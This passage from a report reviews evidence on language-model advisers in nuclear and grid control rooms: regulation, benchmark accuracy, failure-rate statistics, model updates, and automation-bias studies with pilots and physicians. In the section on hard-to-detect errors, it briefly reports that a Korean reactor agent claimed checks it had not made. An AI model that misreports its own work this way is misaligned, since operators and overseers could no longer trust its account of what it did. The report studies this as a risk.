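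On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating these devices (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions for the public. The law firm Katten summarises the paper's main proposal as a scale with two axes, the clinical significance of what a device does and how autonomously it does it. An assistant that recommends ventilator settings for a nurse to approve would be high on clinical significance and lower on autonomy.

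The paper also considers testing a device somewhat as medical boards test doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. Because the company behind a language model may replace it after testing, the paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the device. The agency had received more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to proceed, by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reviewed them.

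## How often is the advice right, and how could that be shown?

In tests published in 2026, language models got from less than a quarter to 98 percent of operational tasks right, depending on the model, the task, and the data and tools the model had. None of these tests took place in a working control room. A single percentage is also a poor measure of danger, because it counts an easily caught error the same as one that looks exactly like good advice.

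### Kinds of wrong advice

The best-known error language models make is inventing facts. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) asked Idaho National Laboratory's assistant, AiVA, for the top five publications on microreactors. One book on its list does not appear to exist, and AiVA credited another to the wrong editor. The books that do exist are about miniature reactors for chemistry, not nuclear power. AiVA runs on GPT-4o, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how often current models make it. An invented limit would be more dangerous than an invented book. In a Texas A&M Engineering article, Zavier Ndum Ndum, who is building a document assistant for nuclear engineers, says general chatbots tend to hallucinate when pressed for details such as safety margins, but the article gives no examples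 or counts.

A true answer can also leave out a condition it depends on. Lybeck and colleagues asked AiVA three times, in different words, how stiff the alloy Inconel 690 is. It answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C) the figure is 125.5, and none of the answers mentioned temperature. AiVA correctly named temperature when they asked what mattered most for this property, but a user would have had to know enough to ask. The insulin advice that did not account for the child's previous dose had the same flaw.

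The three stiffness figures are also a mild case of a model giving different answers to the same question. Asking again is an easy check, but someone has to compare the content of the answers, not just their wording. The answers with 211 and 208 were 95 percent alike on a common measure of shared wording, because only the number differed. Asking again also can't expose an error if the model repeats the same wrong answer every time. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for grid stability studies, runs each model in ten separate sessions because the model's answers vary.

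Sometimes the advice fits the model's diagnosis, but the diagnosis is wrong. In one of Alhazmi's simulated runs, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a change in feed composition and switched on the controls that compensate for it. Half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and moved the setpoints to match. The plant shut down 22 hours into the run. In another run, Claude Sonnet-5 at low reasoning effort mistook a feed problem for a sticking valve, and the plant shut down after 11.6 hours. An operator who checked that advice against the procedure for a sticking valve might have found nothing wrong with it.

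Outdated documents are a known weakness that can cause similar errors, though the evidence here doesn't include a recorded incident. AiVA's training data ended in October 2023, so by June 2025 it lacked the previous 20 months of revisions. Ndum's tool instead retrieves documents, separates out superseded versions and cites the page, which helps only if somebody keeps the document store up to date.

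*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026), a set of 200 handwritten questions about power grids, is the closest test of whether a model will agree with a mistaken operator. One question describes a network with a line out of service, adds an unreliable report that this has cut off bus 7, and asks how much temporary generation bus 7 needs. The model has to check whether bus 7 really is cut off before it calculates anything. GPT-5.4 got 35 of the 40 questions of this type right (87.5 percent), while the average for all ten models was 55 percent. Nobody in these questions repeats or defends the false claim, whereas a confident shift supervisor might.

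A request for advice may make a model's answers less careful. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When Okumura framed the question academically, 92 to 100 percent of the answers included a warning about this. When Okumura asked for practical advice on the same data, only 7 to 18 percent did. A one-sentence follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in 71 to 100 percent of cases. Plant data might give different results, but operators would also be asking for practical advice.

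The hardest error to detect is an explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The Korean reactor agent, for example, reported checks it had not made. Usually there is no instrument log to compare with the explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) considers it difficult, if not impossible, to verify a model's internal reasoning, which conflicts with American nuclear quality rules that require traceable logic. Lee trained a small model on documents about boiling water reactors, then switched off the six artificial neurons that the training had changed most. A score for how closely the answers matched the reference wording fell from 0.150 to 0.139. The neurons evidently contribute to the answers, but the test does not come close to tracing a single recommendation to its cause.

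### Accuracy results from 2026

| Task | Model | Date | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid questions, no tools | GPT-5.4 | November | 73.5% |
| Finding violated grid limits, no tools | GPT-5.4 | November | 62.5% |
| Grid connections, with verified network data | GPT-5.4 | November | 97.5% |
| First diagnosis of a simulated chemical plant | Claude Sonnet-5 | August | 26% |
| Final diagnosis of the same plant | Claude Sonnet-5 | August | 67% |
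| Reactor operator fundamentals exam | Gemma 4 31B, with extra training and retrieval | July | 79.8% |
| Nuclear engineering textbook questions | gpt-oss-120B | June | 79.2% |
| Database queries about heatwaves and cold spells | GPT-4.1 | May | 98.4% |

In grid tests, GPT-5.4 did better when it had verified data or a solver. When Chowdhury and colleagues asked it which parts of a network were connected, it answered 28 of 40 questions correctly from memory and 39 with verified network data. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 found the best places for small generators in 8 of 40 cases alone and in 28 when it could test proposals on a power flow solver over five rounds, which took a median of more than seven minutes per case. A simple rule of thumb with the same solver found the best answer in 22 cases, in a fraction of a second, but its misses were worse than GPT-5.4's.

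Checking for violated limits is the closest of these tasks to an operator's work, and GPT-5.4 got 15 of the 40 questions on it wrong. A missed overload and a false alarm lower the score equally, though a grid operator would not consider them equally bad. The ten models also had trouble recognising when they lacked information. In the category that tested this, they handled 78 percent of the answerable questions correctly, but only 41 percent of the unanswerable ones.

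The most realistic test of nuclear knowledge is an exam the NRC gave to real candidates until 2021. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, chose Gemma 4 31B because it fits on one workstation with no network connection. The unmodified model scored 52 percent, below the pass mark of 80 percent, and passed none of 14 exam papers. After training on about 3,600 other exam questions, and with retrieval from engineering handbooks, it scored 79.8 percent and passed eight papers.

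A human candidate can pass this exam with one answer in five wrong, but must also pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test to get a licence. The fundamentals exam leaves out emergency operating procedures and the plant's technical specifications, the documents a crew would most need help with. Hwang and colleagues removed identical questions from the training material, but reworded versions of some exam questions remained, so the score may be slightly too high.

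*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,239 short questions based on a textbook. The top four scored between 78 and 79 percent overall and were within one percentage point of one another on the true-or-false questions. Such close scores from different models may mean that some of the reference answers are wrong or ambiguous. One sample question is how much natural uranium it takes to make enriched fuel containing 1 kilogram of uranium-235. The answer depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves behind, which isn't given. The expected answer is 200 kilograms, and anything within 15 percent counts as correct, which is reasonable for a textbook exercise but much too wide for a reactor limit.

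The highest score came from the narrowest task. In *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events*, Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn plain-English questions into database queries. All 64 queries were correct, though one result failed later because the model cut its output short. The test used only two questions, repeated for 16 regions and two kinds of weather, and they say that more varied wording needs further testing.

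One experiment can yield several accuracy figures. Besides the two in the table, Alhazmi reports that Sonnet-5 at high effort named a correct cause at some point in 85 percent of its runs, but reached and kept one in only 56 percent. An operator in a hurry may act on the first diagnosis, which was the least accurate.

Advice should be scored independently of the model's own account of its success. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a hidden program to recalculate whether each proposed grid solution is physically valid.

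### 94 percent and one in a million

Bye doubts that accuracy figures like these are very relevant to nuclear process control. He writes that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94 percent of the time, but the nuclear industry works with failure rates of around one in a million. A system that is wrong 6 percent of the time fails about 60,000 times as often as that. Even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would fail about a thousand times as often.

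The two numbers measure slightly different things. Bye doesn't say whether his one in a million is per hour, per year or per demand on the equipment. A wrong answer from an assistant also need not cause a plant failure, because the operator may reject it and the protection system still works. One in a million is a fair standard for equipment that has to work without anyone's help. If a plant's safety analysis counted on an assistant in place of such equipment, Bye's objection would be decisive.

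An assistant that only advises is better compared with the same crew working without it. Crews make mistakes far more often than once in a million tasks, so an adviser could be much less reliable than a protection system and still reduce errors. Bye's framework is compatible with this comparison, because he allows the safety claim to rest on traditional systems instead of the AI and wants plants to validate the whole system, including its users.

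This reply holds only under two conditions. Protection must not depend on the assistant, even indirectly, as it would if a plant cut staff or dropped an independent check because it relied on the assistant. Crews must also make fewer errors with the assistant than without it. A model with 94 percent accuracy could fail this second condition if it is right about the easy faults, which the crew would have diagnosed anyway, and persuasively wrong about the difficult ones. Bye also asks whether operators who mostly monitor and review will keep the skills to step in. If they don't, the comparison has to be with crews as they were before the assistant arrived.

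### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose an assistant has completed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

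p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 39 (Sonnet-5 at high effort, plant shutdowns) | 7.4% |
| 64 (GPT-4.1, database queries) | 4.6% |
| 1,416 (the Greek grid study's software rules) | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A crew that ran one simulator scenario an hour, day and night, would need more than 340 years to complete three million trials. Automated tests are much faster, but they measure the model without the crew. A single failure in n trials also raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testing alone therefore cannot practically show that an assistant meets Bye's standard. Comparison with an unaided crew is more practical, since 300 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1 percent.

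These trials, like those in the Greek grid study, were not fully independent. Sonnet-5's 39 runs covered 13 scenarios, each repeated three times with different measurement noise, and GPT-4.1's 64 queries followed two patterns. A model that handles a scenario once will probably handle it again, so the evidence in both cases is weaker than it appears from the table.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose one question in a thousand comes during a serious disturbance, and the assistant gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall error rate is 0.05 percent. A random sample of 1,416 questions would include only one or two from a disturbance and would have about an even chance of containing no errors. The assistant could therefore pass the test even if it were wrong half the time during serious disturbances, when the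 crew needs it most.

Testers therefore have to run their trials on the rare events themselves and report each type separately. To show an error rate below 1 percent for a stuck valve combined with a faulty level sensor, they need about 300 error-free trials of that combination, with the timing, plant state and operator's wording varied as they would be in reality. Misra and colleagues recommend reporting failures by case and by plant, because an overall score can hide failures concentrated in a few situations.

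### Why an update restarts the count

The calculation treats every trial as a test of the same system. A new model has its own failure rate, so a plant can't combine the new model's failure-free runs with the old one's. If the plant repeats all 1,416 tests after an update and finds no failures, the bound for the new version is still 0.2 percent, not the 0.1 percent that combining both sets of tests would give.

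*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports how programming results changed between versions of Anthropic's Claude. Sonnet 4 produced JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra data. A person might ignore the extra data, but a validator that expects a fixed format could reject every proposal. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests and then failed one the next day. The paper attributes this to a possible unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. The tests were few and manual.

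The model is only one of the parts that can change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new prompts, changes to the retrieval software and revised documents as other changes that can alter behaviour, and these may not appear in the host application's code. The parts also affect one another. Hwang and colleagues tried two ways of cutting the handbooks into passages for retrieval. Following the chapter structure worked better with the original Gemma model, but fixed-length passages worked better after the extra training. A plant that chose how to cut its handbooks before training the model would have ended up with the worse method.

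A plant can at least find out what an update has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests and measuring

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the question to a person or authorising an action. If 40 of 2,000 requests have a different outcome, D is 2 percent, and engineers know which 40 to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses any change within an answer, so if the old version gives a pressure limit of 15 bar and the new one 18, D stays at zero. *RADE* therefore pairs it with a check of correctness, and adds a fresh set of requests to the fixed one.

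A plant can avoid unannounced updates by running a model on its own computers and freezing it along with its prompts, software and documents. Earlier test results then still apply, but the model's known errors remain, and the documents can't stay frozen for long because plants revise their procedures. Limits enforced by ordinary software are easier to carry over to a new model. In the Greek grid study, the same rule layer held with four different models. A plant that changed models would therefore need to measure again how often the answers are right, but it would need much less new evidence that the model cannot act without approval.

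## What do people do when the advice is wrong?

People often follow wrong advice. In experiments, pilots, students and doctors acted on wrong advice from an automated aid even when other evidence contradicted it. People also reject good advice, and a plant has to account for both mistakes to tell whether its crews do better with an assistant. No published experiment appears to have tested licensed nuclear operators with a language model that sometimes gives wrong advice, so the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from other professions.

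### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias is accepting an aid's output instead of checking the evidence. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Suppose a feedwater valve sticks and the assistant reports a faulty level sensor. A crew that accepts this without comparing the other two level channels makes a commission error. If the crew misses the low feed flow because the assistant's summary left it out, it makes an omission error.

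In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people never look at the contrary evidence, while in the strong form they see it and follow the aid anyway. A clearer display might help with the weak form but would do little for the strong one. They also point out that the term applies only when contrary evidence is available. An accident report that blames automation bias would miss the real cause if the operator had no other source of information or had an impossible workload.

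Complacency is closely related to the omission error. People monitor a system less carefully once it has proved reliable, so they miss its occasional failures. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that an aid with 95 percent accuracy may do the most harm after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

The opposite mistake is to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the aid make an error. Researchers call this disuse or algorithm aversion. It may have affected the results of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians. Physicians who could consult a language model did not diagnose significantly better than those with conventional resources, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The physicians may have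 distrusted good answers or asked poor questions. Either way, the model's own score was a poor predictor of how well people would do with it. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the researcher Mike Rayo argues for measuring people and AI together on a range of difficult cases.

One way to measure both mistakes at once is signal detection theory, which *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes for language models in nuclear plants. If H is the share of right advice that a crew accepts and F the share of wrong advice it accepts, the crew's ability to tell them apart is

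d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Imagine a crew that accepts 95 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice. Its d′ is about 1.4. After a stern warning about hallucinations, it accepts 70 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong. It now makes far fewer commission errors, but d′ is still about 1.4. The crew has become more suspicious without getting any better at recognising a wrong answer, and it throws away nearly a third of the good ones.

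### Engine fires and a simulated process plant

The research began in cockpits. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, some pilots in a simulator used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was *not* on fire. Three quarters of them did so. A quarter of those using a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine, so some pilots would have made this mistake without the automation.

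In later trials, a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The article suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than blind faith, because a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. A control room operator who looks up from another task to find a confident diagnosis on the screen would be in much the same position.

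When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, some "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Interviews after an incident are therefore a poor way to find out whether an operator checked the assistant's advice, and a plant would need a log of the displays the operator opened. In the same experiment, telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more often and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way.

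In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students. They performed a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

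| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figures for the 12 events come from subtracting the first row from the last. The aid improved the overall score, but when it failed, the students who had it did only about half as well as those without it. They got about 11 more events right when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. If a mistake at one of those 12 events had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake at any other event, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a control room the difference in harm could easily be larger, since the events an assistant gets wrong are likely to include the unusual ones.

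On average, the students followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Their average guess was that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, below the actual 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Telling operators how often an assistant is wrong may therefore change their behaviour very little if checking still takes effort they would rather spend elsewhere.

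*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports the early experiment closest to plant operation. Participants ran a simulated process and diagnosed its faults. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, which made them faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then it failed without warning, disappearing for some participants and giving wrong advice to others.

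Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than losing the aid did. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer but lost only a little accuracy, because they noticed it was gone and started to diagnose the fault themselves. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should show when it is less certain. Their result also supports assistants that sometimes decline to answer, like the one at the GE Vernova plants, because an operator can recover from a missing answer more easily than from a plausible wrong one. However, the experiment covered only the first time the aid failed, and people who have just caught an aid in an error may be more careful the next time, or stop using it.

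### Pilots with a chat assistant

In the first cockpit simulation with a language model, none of the pilots who had a chat assistant passed the first scenario, and only 36 percent passed the second. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 23 pilots to one of two assistants (*A Pilot Study*, 2025). The chat assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with retrieval from aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport documents. Pilots could type or talk to it. The other assistant, LISA, compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and issued short warnings without being asked.

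Both scenarios recreated fatal accidents at a mountain airport on a very hot day, when thin air reduces engine power and lift. In the first, the engine had a partial fault and turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. All 11 pilots with the chat assistant took off and crashed, while 80 percent of those with LISA avoided the accident.

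In the second scenario the engine worked normally, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb slowly enough not to stall. They had two attempts. Every pilot with LISA succeeded, compared with four of the 11 with the chat assistant. Nine of those 11 did not consult the assistant. The other two asked it about the flaps and crashed after it recommended extending them slightly, which helps most training aircraft but not this one.

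Those two crashes clearly show how a commission error happens. Most pilots already believed that some flap was right, and Arnold and colleagues describe how the model's answer removed a pilot's doubts. The correct setting was in the aircraft's 419-page handbook. The pilots could have looked it up while planning the flight, when they had no time limit, but hardly at the start of the runway.

It is much less clear that the chat assistant made the group as a whole do worse. The experiment had no group without an assistant, and at least five of the seven pilots who failed the second scenario had not asked the model anything. In the first scenario, the assistant's main weakness was probably that it responded only to questions, so it could not alert a pilot who had not noticed that the engine was turning too slowly.

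The comparison between the two assistants was also uneven, because LISA received the aircraft's speed, position and engine readings from the simulator and the chat assistant did not. A language model that had the same data and could speak without being prompted might have done much better, and a current model might also have got the flaps right. LISA's developers ran the test themselves, on the kind of accident LISA was built to recognise. They also left out pilots who refused to fly in such conditions, although refusing was a safe choice. The experiment is good evidence for short, timely warnings that draw on live data, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm chat assistants do.

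It also included a case of disuse. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's warnings, gave it the lowest rating for helpfulness, and blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

### Doctors and deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested wrong advice from a language model more directly, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

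The group given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases with flawed advice and 90.5 percent without the flaws.

Three of the six cases contained an error. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points, twice the average. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the difference in scores is the benefit that group got from ChatGPT. Physicians with no assistant might have scored between the two groups. The training was not enough to prevent the loss, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

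Stein reports on an American experiment that measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, the advice would have to be sound in roughly 72 to 80 percent of cases for the gains to offset the losses. Current models may well achieve that on average, but clinicians decide case by case, and an average doesn't show whether the advice in a particular case is sound.

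People seem to be poor at judging when the advice is wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students made diagnoses with and without an AI tool. With the tool, accuracy improved for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

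### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Licensed operators may be harder to mislead than the students who are easy to recruit for studies. Operators train for years on one plant, and several studies suggest that this kind of knowledge gives some protection against wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with suggestions from an AI (not a language model). In about 7 percent of cases, a wrong suggestion overturned a correct judgement. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it.

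The 7 percent that Rosbach and colleagues found is close to the 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical studies, and far below the rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong instructions. Some of the gap between students and experts comes from the use of different denominators. Skitka counted only the events where the aid was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues counted correct judgements that bad advice reversed.

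Experience doesn't always help. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which wrong suggestions reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience, and a cockpit study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. After years of reliable automation, those pilots may have come to expect an alert. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that studies have reached different conclusions about whether domain experts show automation bias at all, and that too few studies test a system's intended users.

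The best evidence from nuclear control rooms concerns an older form of automation. Automation researchers often cite the "lumberjack effect", the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens it when it fails. An analysis of 18 studies supported this, but few of them had used real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, where a computerised system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse than crews with less, and on one measure their awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

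Four researchers who had developed or tested the model replied in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Their main objection is that the valve failed and the procedure system did not. Coping with a broken valve is what the system was there to help with, so it is no surprise that more of it did no harm. They also object that:

- eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference
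- the awareness measure asked which readings were important, and not what those readings were at the time
- the operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop followed the pattern that the model predicts.

The first objection is decisive for a language model copilot. The simulator study is encouraging in showing that expert crews can deal with a plant fault while a reliable aid helps them, but an aid that gives wrong advice poses a different problem. Wickens and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in real control rooms.

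Nuclear researchers have only begun to study that problem with language models. In *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wrote that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation relate to trust in these models. They were running experiments on whether colour-coding an answer by confidence changes how people use it, and were comparing university students with laboratory employees. Boring, Spielman and colleagues describe the laboratory's evaluation framework in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (2026). The framework is a plan for evaluating models rather than a trial of one, and it includes tests with people as well as tests of the software.

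*A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs* (2026), by Kang at KAERI, lists errors that over-reliance could cause in a main control room: accepting a misdiagnosis, entering the wrong procedure and leaving out an essential safety action. It proposes a way to design against them but does not report an experiment. The Greek grid study did not involve operators either. The Halden project has the simulator and the access to operators that a trial would need. The draft programme in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2026) includes simulator studies of overview displays, alarm sounds and peer checking, but the only talk with language models in its title is about cybersecurity.

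Experts are probably better at resisting wrong advice about faults they know well than about new ones, because they are more able to compare the advice with a diagnosis of their own. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) studied five crews of licensed operators in emergency scenarios that their procedures did not fully cover. It found signs of bias in their decision-making, with no language model involved. Developers promote copilots for these situations, so crews may use the assistant most in the situations where their expertise gives them the least protection against wrong advice.

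### Explanations, time pressure and crews

A fluent explanation can help people on average and still fail to protect them from a wrong answer. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's errors in. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning did best. But in the American experiment with the biased AI, adding explanations only reduced the loss from 11.3 points to 9.1, and the difference was not statistically significant.

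These results are compatible, because step-by-step reasoning gives an expert more places to spot a mistake, but only in steps the expert can check. If the reasoning is sound but starts from a wrong reading, such as one from a faulty pressure sensor, an operator who follows the steps will reach the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. In a control room, an explanation is most useful when it names an instrument that would read differently if the diagnosis were wrong.

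Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis. Commission errors would therefore be more likely when a model recommends what to do than when it summarises the plant's state, even if it were equally accurate at both.

Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but not more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues gave them limited time for half of the images, and they leaned more heavily on the AI for those. Researchers often express this reliance as a weight of advice,

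w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's first estimate, A the advice and F the final answer. A pathologist who first estimates 40 percent, sees a suggestion of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice about 0.3, and general practitioners in a study of AI cancer risk scores gave it about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is quite sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as oneself. But an operator cannot average two diagnoses of a stuck valve, and has to act on one or the other, so a moderate pull towards the advice may end in complete acceptance.

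Other experiments on time pressure had mixed results, and in some of them people relied on automation less when time was short. Workload also has mixed effects. Ziadeh and Knoche find that overloaded users either accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it, and that nobody yet understands why they respond differently. The pilots who abandoned their chat assistant complained that it was wordy, a more practical explanation than distrust. Low workload doesn't guarantee that people check advice well, since researchers have also found automation bias in medical tasks that people did one at a time.

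A second person helps less than one might expect. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that another has checked. Reactor crews are better organised, with separate roles and a supervisor who is supposed to challenge a diagnosis, but they can check each other independently only if they have separate information. If the reactor operator and the supervisor both read the assistant's summary before they look at the panels, the same error could mislead them both.

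Training and culture can also turn human control into a formality. In 2003, American operators of the Patriot air defence system fired on two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three people. The operators had the authority to overrule the system. According to Stein, an analysis attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets, and found that training had not sufficiently emphasised checking it independently.

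### Loss of skill

Operators can catch a wrong diagnosis only if they can still diagnose the problem themselves. Skitka's students used their aid for just over an hour, and the other experiments were also short, so they could not show how years of use affect this ability. Most of what researchers know about that comes from aviation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. In the same article, NASA research psychologist Stephen Casner said that automation creates new opportunities for mistakes by pilots who do not understand what the machine is doing and may not be paying attention.

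The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is the usual example. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not take the actions needed to recover manually. Stein uses the case to show how skills shaped by automation can fail when the automation does, but warns against reducing it to automation bias. The crew had to take over suddenly in a situation they did not understand, and they did not follow wrong advice.

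A copilot that only advises should erode manual skills less than an autopilot does, because the operator still works the controls. It does put diagnostic skill at risk, because an operator who reads the assistant's answer first gets less practice at working out the cause from the instruments. Stein expects the same gradual loss of skill among safety reviewers if AI takes over their routine checks, and argues that those involved would find it hard to notice because the work continues at the same pace.

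Operators would get less hands-on practice at work with new reactor designs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), operators of advanced reactors may take few manual actions in routine operation and will mostly monitor, diagnose and deal with exceptions. If an assistant also does the first diagnosis, the plant would have to give operators regular simulator practice without it so that they can still tell when it is wrong.

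## What happens to written procedures when operators can ask a model?

Emergency operating procedures do not require a nuclear crew to know the cause of a fault, so a crew that has misjudged it can often still bring the plant to a safe state. A language model could make these procedures easier to find and follow, but operators might be tempted to ask it for advice instead of opening them. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* includes a sample request for the assistant to analyse the temperatures and "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". At a licensed plant, operators answer that question by checking the conditions in an approved procedure.

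### Acting before the cause is known

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators took a high water-level reading to mean the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that the procedures of the time required workers to diagnose the accident before they could choose their steps. Even a crew with the right diagnosis got little help from a procedure if the equipment it named was broken.

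The procedures that replaced them start from symptoms. After a reactor shutdown, crews at many American plants open the same procedure, E-0, whatever the cause. They follow its steps to check pressures, levels, flows and radiation, and move to a more specific procedure if the readings require one. The crew also monitors a short list of critical safety functions, such as core cooling, and has a procedure for restoring each of them. In its *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*, the NRC says the new procedures should cover "a broad range of accidents and multiple equipment failures".

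Most steps have two columns. This simplified example concerns auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply to the steam generators:

| Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
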